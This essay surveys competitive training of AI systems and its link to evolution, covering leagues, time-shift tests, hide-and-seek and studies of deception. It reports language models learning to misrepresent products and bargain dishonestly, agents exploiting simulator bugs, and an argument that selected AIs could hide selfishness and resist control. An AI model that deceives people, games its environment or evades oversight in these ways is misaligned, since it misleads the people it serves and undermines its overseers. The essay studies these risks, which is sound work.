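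Competitive coevolution fits both versions, if learning counts as a form of evolution. Quality diversity fits the final league only loosely. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the exploiters as a way to cover the different styles available at the main agents' current level, which is a kind of diversity. But Anne and colleagues distinguish self-play, which aims for the most robust solution, from quality diversity, which aims for all the ways to beat a given opponent. AlphaStar's exploiters were closer to quality diversity in this sense, and its main agents, the ones meant for use, were closer to self-play.

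### Opponents from the past and the future

A variant's win rate during training is a poor measure of progress because its opponents are changing too. To address this problem in simulated coevolution, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed in 1995 to save the best individual of every generation and, after the run, play each one against the opponents of all earlier generations. Researchers later added opponents from subsequent generations.

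Biologists do the same in time-shift experiments, which use frozen samples instead of saved programs to test hosts and parasites against opponents from other times. The disc game gives an idea of what to look for. The table compares version 40 of the self-play learner, with η = 0.1, to a learner in a steady arms race.

| Opponent | Version 40 in an arms race | Version 40 in the disc game |
|---|---|---|
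| Distant past (versions 0 to 8) | Wins | Loses |
| Recent past (9 to 39) | Wins | Wins |
| Near future (41 to 71) | Loses | Loses |
| Distant future (72 to 103) | Loses | Wins |

The two columns agree in the middle rows, so only tests against distant opponents can distinguish escalation from fluctuation. Biologists can test only the samples they happened to freeze, which may not include opponents that distant.

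Testing against every old opponent from a run can't show how a competitor would do against opponents from outside that run. Simione and Nolfi (2019) therefore distinguish local progress (against current competitors), historical progress (against old ones) and global progress (against new ones). They judged that no earlier competitive coevolution experiment had shown long-term global progress, and that the most common result was a cycle in which similar strategies kept disappearing and coming back.

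Three of the newer systems look more like escalation than fluctuation. AlphaStar's main agents made both historical and global progress, R-Diverse's solver probably did too (the samples were small), and the Capture the Flag agents improved against people.

KataGo's nine rounds of defence are the clearest case of historical progress without global progress. The defended versions could usually beat old adversaries but remained vulnerable to new ones, so a time-shift experiment on those nine rounds alone would have made the program look much safer than it was.

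Fluctuation is clearest in the disc game and in the successive choices of fictitious play. The two patterns can also coexist, as they did among AlphaStar's exploiters and main agents. Both occurred in the same line of Core War champions when Kumar and colleagues used a history of one opponent. The swings between PopuLoRA's teachers and students could be either pattern, and distinguishing them would require matches between students and teachers from different points in the run.

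### What populations change in the dispute over evolution

Writers who defend evolution as an analogy for AI training don't need a population of models for the analogy to hold. The argument in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* about blind adjustment of inner parameters applies to a lone network as much as to a league. For these writers, a league changes what training rewards, but they would worry about unintended goals even without one.

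The objection that gradient descent has no population and no rivals is reasonable for ordinary training but weaker for Capture the Flag or PopuLoRA. Plain self-play is in between, since its learner has a rival but no population.

Capture the Flag fits the "outer" and "inner" algorithms in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* unusually well, because its outer loop altered the rewards and learning rates that its inner loop used. A critic can answer that engineers wrote the learning algorithm and the outer loop adjusted only thirteen reward weights and a handful of settings, whereas natural selection had to produce the brain's learning algorithms from scratch.

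Adaptive dynamics gives some support to both sides. Defenders say that selection can reduce to climbing a gradient, and Dieckmann and Law derived such a result from individual births and deaths. But the slope in their equation changes whenever the residents do. They treat evolution in a constant environment as a special case and consider maximisation inadequate for describing coevolution. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues similarly argue that only narrow classes of games have an exact counterpart in optimisation. The mathematics therefore supports comparing evolution with self-play more than with training a network to lower a fixed loss.

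The comparison also has to be made one feature at a time. For instance, OpenAI's published method for training an attacker against a population of defenders has rivals and a moving objective, but no reproduction. Arguments about AI that rely on an arms race could therefore apply to this method, but not arguments that rely on some variants leaving more descendants than others.

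## What goals competition among variants rewards

A reward is a number the training rules assign, such as +1 for a win. Behaviour is what a model does to earn it. A goal is an outcome the model keeps pursuing when its circumstances change, by new means if necessary. Competition directly shapes behaviour, but the goal behind it can be hard to determine.

Suppose an agent in a game of hide-and-seek learns to lock away the ramps that seekers use to climb over walls. Its goal may be to stay hidden or to keep ramps from seekers, or it may have no goal, only a habit that training rewarded. To find out which, researchers would have to change the game, for example by making the walls too high to climb, and see whether the agent still locks the ramps away. They have rarely run such tests on models trained in competition, so most of the evidence is about behaviour rather than goals.

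### One reward, different lessons

In AlphaStar's league, main agents and exploiters both earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but they learned different things because they met different opponents. Suppose a general strategy wins 60 per cent of games against everyone, while a surprise attack wins 90 per cent against the current main agents and 20 per cent against everyone else. If the current main agents make up a share q of the opponents, the attack wins

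0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

of its games, which is more than 60 per cent only when q is above 57 per cent. A main exploiter that plays only the current main agents should learn the attack. A main agent that meets them in 35 per cent of its games would win just 44.5 per cent with the attack, so it should learn the general strategy.

Training against a narrow mix of opponents rewards specialisation. An extreme example is the adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. A broad mix rewards robustness, and AlphaStar's main agents became much harder to exploit when they trained alongside exploiters. But training only rewards an agent for fixing weaknesses that some opponent exploits. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new adversaries.

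### Harming rivals

In a two-player zero-sum game, lowering the rival's score is the same as raising one's own. In other games, the two can differ. Suppose one action earns a learner 2 points and its rival 3, while another earns the learner 1 point and costs the rival 1. A learner rewarded for its own score should choose the first action, while one rewarded for its lead over its rival should choose the second.

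Even if the reward counts only a variant's own score, overwriting the lowest-ranked variants with copies of others can create an incentive to harm rivals, because pushing a rival down the ranking helps a variant survive. This incentive weakens as the population grows. Taking a point from one rival lowers the rivals' average score by 1/3 of a point in a population of four, but by only 1/29 of a point in a population of thirty.

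There is little evidence that competition produces a preference for harming rivals. The Capture the Flag population evolved larger penalties for enemy captures, but its evolved rewards also helped agents capture more flags when they played without opponents.

### Bluffing

Games with hidden information can reward misleading an opponent. Take a simplified hand of poker with one chip in the pot. The first player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and may bet one chip. An opponent who calls a bluff wins two chips, and one who calls a strong hand loses one. If a fraction f of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

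2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1,

which is zero when f is 1/3. A player who bluffs less than this gives the opponent a reason to fold every time, and a player who bluffs more gives the opponent a reason to call every time. At equilibrium, then, one bet in three is a bluff (provided worthless hands are common enough), although the reward counts only chips.

Whether a league rewards bluffing also depends on its mix of opponents. Each bluff loses a chip against opponents who always call and wins one against opponents who always fold. In a league full of callers, members would learn never to bluff.

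The evidence on whether competition rewards deception in language models is mixed. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid for contracts deceived by default, but explicit permission to deceive made them lie more without winning more. GPT-5's density of deceptive claims rose from 0.64 to 0.78, while its win rate stayed below 0.12. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning for business results raised a model's deception rate by only two points, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifty steps is a short run, so this is weak evidence that longer training would be harmless.

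### Hide-and-seek and the control of resources

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of agents competing over objects. In this OpenAI experiment, teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers trained in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders earned +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching an object. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Either team could lock an object in place, and only the team that locked it could unlock it.

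At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelters.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" relied on a quirk of the simulator that let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. Agents also exploited small errors in the physics, and some hiders fled the play area behind a shield of boxes.

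The experiment shows that competition can reward controlling resources even when the reward function doesn't include them. It also shows that competition rewards whatever the simulator allows, including behavior its designers never intended. Control helped agents win because the objects were scarce and determined who could see whom. Go and poker have no comparable objects for an agent to seize.

The hide-and-seek experiments are weak evidence that the agents wanted resources for their own sake. One set of weights controlled both hiders and seekers, so whatever the network pursued had to depend on its role. Baker and colleagues also retrained the network on five other tasks. It did slightly better than a network starting from scratch on three of them, but it learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly, even though it had built shelters in millions of games. They had replaced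 its final layer before these tests, so the results mainly measure reusable skills and can't rule out a general drive to control objects.

### Survival and copying

Neither hide-and-seek nor AlphaStar's final league rewarded survival. The reward that reinforcement learning acts on does not include whether engineers later keep or delete the weights.

In Capture the Flag, winning agents overwrote losing ones, so traits that helped agents win could spread by copying. Because copying depended only on an agent's measured rating, an agent that tried to get itself copied would have had no advantage over one that just tried to win, unless it could raise its rating some other way.

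But copying can spread traits that nobody meant to reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave the same arithmetic problems to 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model wrote its replacement's prompt by altering the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that altered the prompts knew about payments or bankruptcy.

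In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so it had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote cost one unit. In a third version, researchers replaced two agents at random each round to show the effect of changing the prompts without selection. The figures are averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

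| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used 160 lasted until the seventeenth. Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get these problems right, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

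The prompts that spread under this charge included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". None of the prompts Pilgrim and colleagues quote mentions money or survival. The population changed as if its members were trying to stay solvent, although none of them were. However, each agent earned its money without affecting the others, so the experiment involved selection but not strategic rivalry.

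### Moloch's Bargain

Competing for an audience's approval might erode honesty in a similar way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social-media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

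El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce whichever of two versions most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of both versions.

They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new items in each domain. In the table, the gain is a trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other figures are the shares of outputs, before and after training, that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in elections and social media).

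| Training | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Election gain | Disinformation | Social-media gain | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9% to 1.4% | 2.4 | 5.7% to 7.0% | 5.4 | 1.7% to 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3% to 2.4% | 4.2 | 5.1% to 6.4% | 2.8 | 7.8% to 6.6% |
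| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Deception rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric also rose, by 6 to 13 per cent in relative terms. One trained model described a smartwatch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

The paper's headline numbers are more dramatic because they are relative changes. The largest, a 188.6 per cent rise in social-media disinformation, is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Some of the paired headline figures also come from different models or methods. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14.0 per cent rise in deception, but the gain is from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama with text feedback.

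El and Zou found that human reviewers mostly agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 100 outputs. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was real. But the rise in deception depended partly on the audience. When the simulated people had demographic profiles instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by averages of 18 and 19 per cent. The average rise in election disinformation disappeared, and the rise in social-media disinformation shrank from 71 to 9 per cent.

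The main comparison is between trained and untrained models. A model trained on versions picked at random would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself. Random replacement served this purpose in the market experiment. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

In this experiment, two outputs of one model competed, rather than variants that trained against each other. The audience stayed the same, and no opponent learned to counter a successful pitch. The results are therefore evidence about training for approval, and only indirect evidence about leagues.

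Co-trained rivals could make the problem worse. Suppose an exaggerated pitch beats an honest one 56 per cent of the time. Once every seller exaggerates, each is back to winning half its contests, and the customers know less. A seller who then returns to honesty wins only 44 per cent. But customers who also learned might stop believing the exaggerations, and El and Zou suggest that real users could penalise fabricated claims.

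### When both sides can gain

A buyer and a seller can both gain from a sale, so selling is not a zero-sum game. If a buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and a seller would accept as little as $1, any deal between those prices creates $1 of gain for them to share. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over several rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price, and a deal closed once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with its own profit as the reward. In some runs it learned one role against a frozen opponent, and in others it learned both roles by playing against itself, using the same weights for each.

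Training against a frozen opponent moved the price in the trained side's favour by 35 to 47 per cent of the available gain. On an honesty scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5.2 rated trained buyers about 0.35 points lower than before training and trained sellers up to 0.72 points lower. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer lost money on the deals.

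Self-play produced splits that favoured the seller. It also led to fewer deals, which lost up to 14 per cent of the available gain. When neither side knew the other's limit, buyers became slightly more trusting even though sellers became less honest by 0.24 to 0.43 points.

Hard bargaining can benefit a seller even when it reduces the total gain from trade. A seller that raises its share of the gain from 50 to 70 per cent comes out ahead as long as more than 71 per cent of the deals still close. If 71 per cent close, the buyer's average gain falls from 50 to 21 per cent of what was available.

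Dishonesty did not always explain the profits, though. Without messages, trained buyers lost nearly all of their price advantage in the setting the researchers tested, whereas trained sellers kept theirs but closed far fewer deals. The buyers seem to have profited from what they wrote, and the sellers mainly from aggressive offers. Among five untrained models, agents that knew the other side's limit sent misleading messages but still got the smaller share. Their uninformed opponents opened with more ambitious prices, and the advantage this gave them outweighed their later concessions.

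The training results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and none of the agents, trained or untrained, had any memory of earlier negotiations. Repeated dealings can reward honesty, because a cheated partner can refuse to trade again. Competition between teams can also reward cooperation. In hide-and-seek, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

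Selection does not reliably produce cooperation, either. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language-model agents repeatedly decide how much to give one another. The top half of each generation survived and passed on advice to new agents. Under the same rules, cooperation grew over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and did not change reliably with Gemini 1.5, so the outcome depended heavily on the model. The experiment had no version without selection, so the way new agents wrote their strategies may explain some of the change.

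### Does selection favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will tend to make AI systems selfish. He applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: AI agents will differ, new ones will resemble old ones, and companies and armies will copy the most effective ones. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it should usually do better. Agents that deceive people and seek power would therefore spread, even if some developers built agents that did not.

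Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over a person's job often is too.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet most breeders have selected for obedience and against aggression. Which traits are favored depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to build, keep and release, so Boudry and Friederich call today's systems domesticated. They argue that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

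They also answer the objection that an AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Only an AI that was already selfish would do this, so the objection assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be very dangerous. They point out that domesticated animals are not necessarily safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs.

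Every population in this history is domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because engineers wrote the rules for copying and removing variants. This is a good reason to doubt that such training favours selfishness in general, but a weaker reason to expect good behaviour. In the market experiment, researchers controlled reproduction completely, and accuracy still collapsed under a rule that only charged for tokens. A developer who keeps whichever variants win will also keep any deception that helped them win, unless the tests detect it.

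The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they fear that selection for cognitive capacity may erode human control. They also argue that people will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Their success with traits they could see, such as aggression, is less reassuring about traits that help a system pass the breeder's tests.

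Boudry also denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. The deception from a wing pattern affects how many copies of the gene for it there will be, but Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

By this standard, the Capture the Flag agents and PopuLoRA's teachers and students had more at stake during training than a deployed chatbot does, because their results decided which of them the procedure copied. But Boudry expects drives such as self-preservation to need something like millions of rounds of selection in the wild, and PopuLoRA's main experiment made about 20 replacements in each group.
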